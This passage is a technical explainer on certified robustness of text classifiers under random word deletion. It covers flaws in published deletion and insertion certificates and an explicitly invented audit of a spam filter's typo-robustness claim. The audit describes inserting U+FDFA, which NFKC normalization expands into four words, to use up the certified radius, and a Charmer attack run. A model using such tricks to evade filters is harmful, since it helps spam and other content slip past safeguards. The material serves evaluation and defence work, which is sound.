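The published formula for the number of deletions also needs replacing. In one counterexample, the text has three words, each word is deleted with probability 0.3, and the base classifier answers B if the third word is missing and the first is present, and A otherwise. A gets 79% of the vote and B gets 21%. The formula gives a radius of at least 2, but deleting only the third word raises B's share to 70% and changes the prediction to B.

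The insertion certificate is harder to fix, because an inserted word can have any vector in the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues point out that the reported radii are smaller than the largest distance between two word vectors, so the edit radius is 0 at every length. Zhang and colleagues' measurements support this. With BERT and a radius of 2, the certificate covered about 53% of random insertions chosen from the 5 nearest words, and 11% of those chosen from the 50 nearest.

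For typos, the repaired certificate makes no difference, because it covers only deletions of whole words.

### An invented claim, audited

In this invented example, a company says its spam filter is "certifiably robust to 5 typos" on one 180-word message. The filter deletes 90% of the whitespace-separated words from each copy of the message before tokenizing it. It labelled 3,660 of 4,000 copies spam and the other 340 not spam.

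| Check | Finding | Remaining radius |
|---|---|---|
| Company's calculation | raw vote shares of 91.5% and 8.5% | 5 words |
| Confidence limits | 90.6% and 9.4% | 4 words |
| Permitted edits | senders can add and delete spaces | 2 characters |
| Normalizer | one raw character can expand into four words | 1 character |

The company had put the raw shares into the formula. With 95% confidence limits instead, the difference between the shares is 0.812, just short of the 0.819 needed for a radius of 5 words. The radius is therefore 4 words, which converts to 2 arbitrary characters.

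The deployed service also applies NFKC normalization before splitting the text into words. A sender can insert the Arabic character U+FDFA, which expands into four words and can cause four word edits. That single insertion can use up the whole word-level radius, so the certificate covers only one arbitrary character edit. If the service rejected characters that expand, the character-level radius would be 2 again. The service cuts messages at 300 words, but one or two edits can't bring this message near that limit.

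The reviewer also finds that the deployed filter uses 100 copies per message. After four word edits, the certificate guarantees "spam" only 56% of the vote. In that worst case, a vote among 100 copies gives the wrong label about one time in ten, compared with less than one time in 10,000 for a vote among 1,000.

Finally, the reviewer runs Charmer for one round, with U+FDFA added to the alphabet. One edited message gets only 48 spam votes out of 100. With 4,000 new copies, it gets 2,400 spam votes (60%), so the first result was sampling error and the certificate stands.

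The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the smoothed classifier still labels this message "spam" after any one insertion, deletion or substitution of a Unicode code point in the raw text. The deployed filter should use 1,000 copies to return that label reliably.
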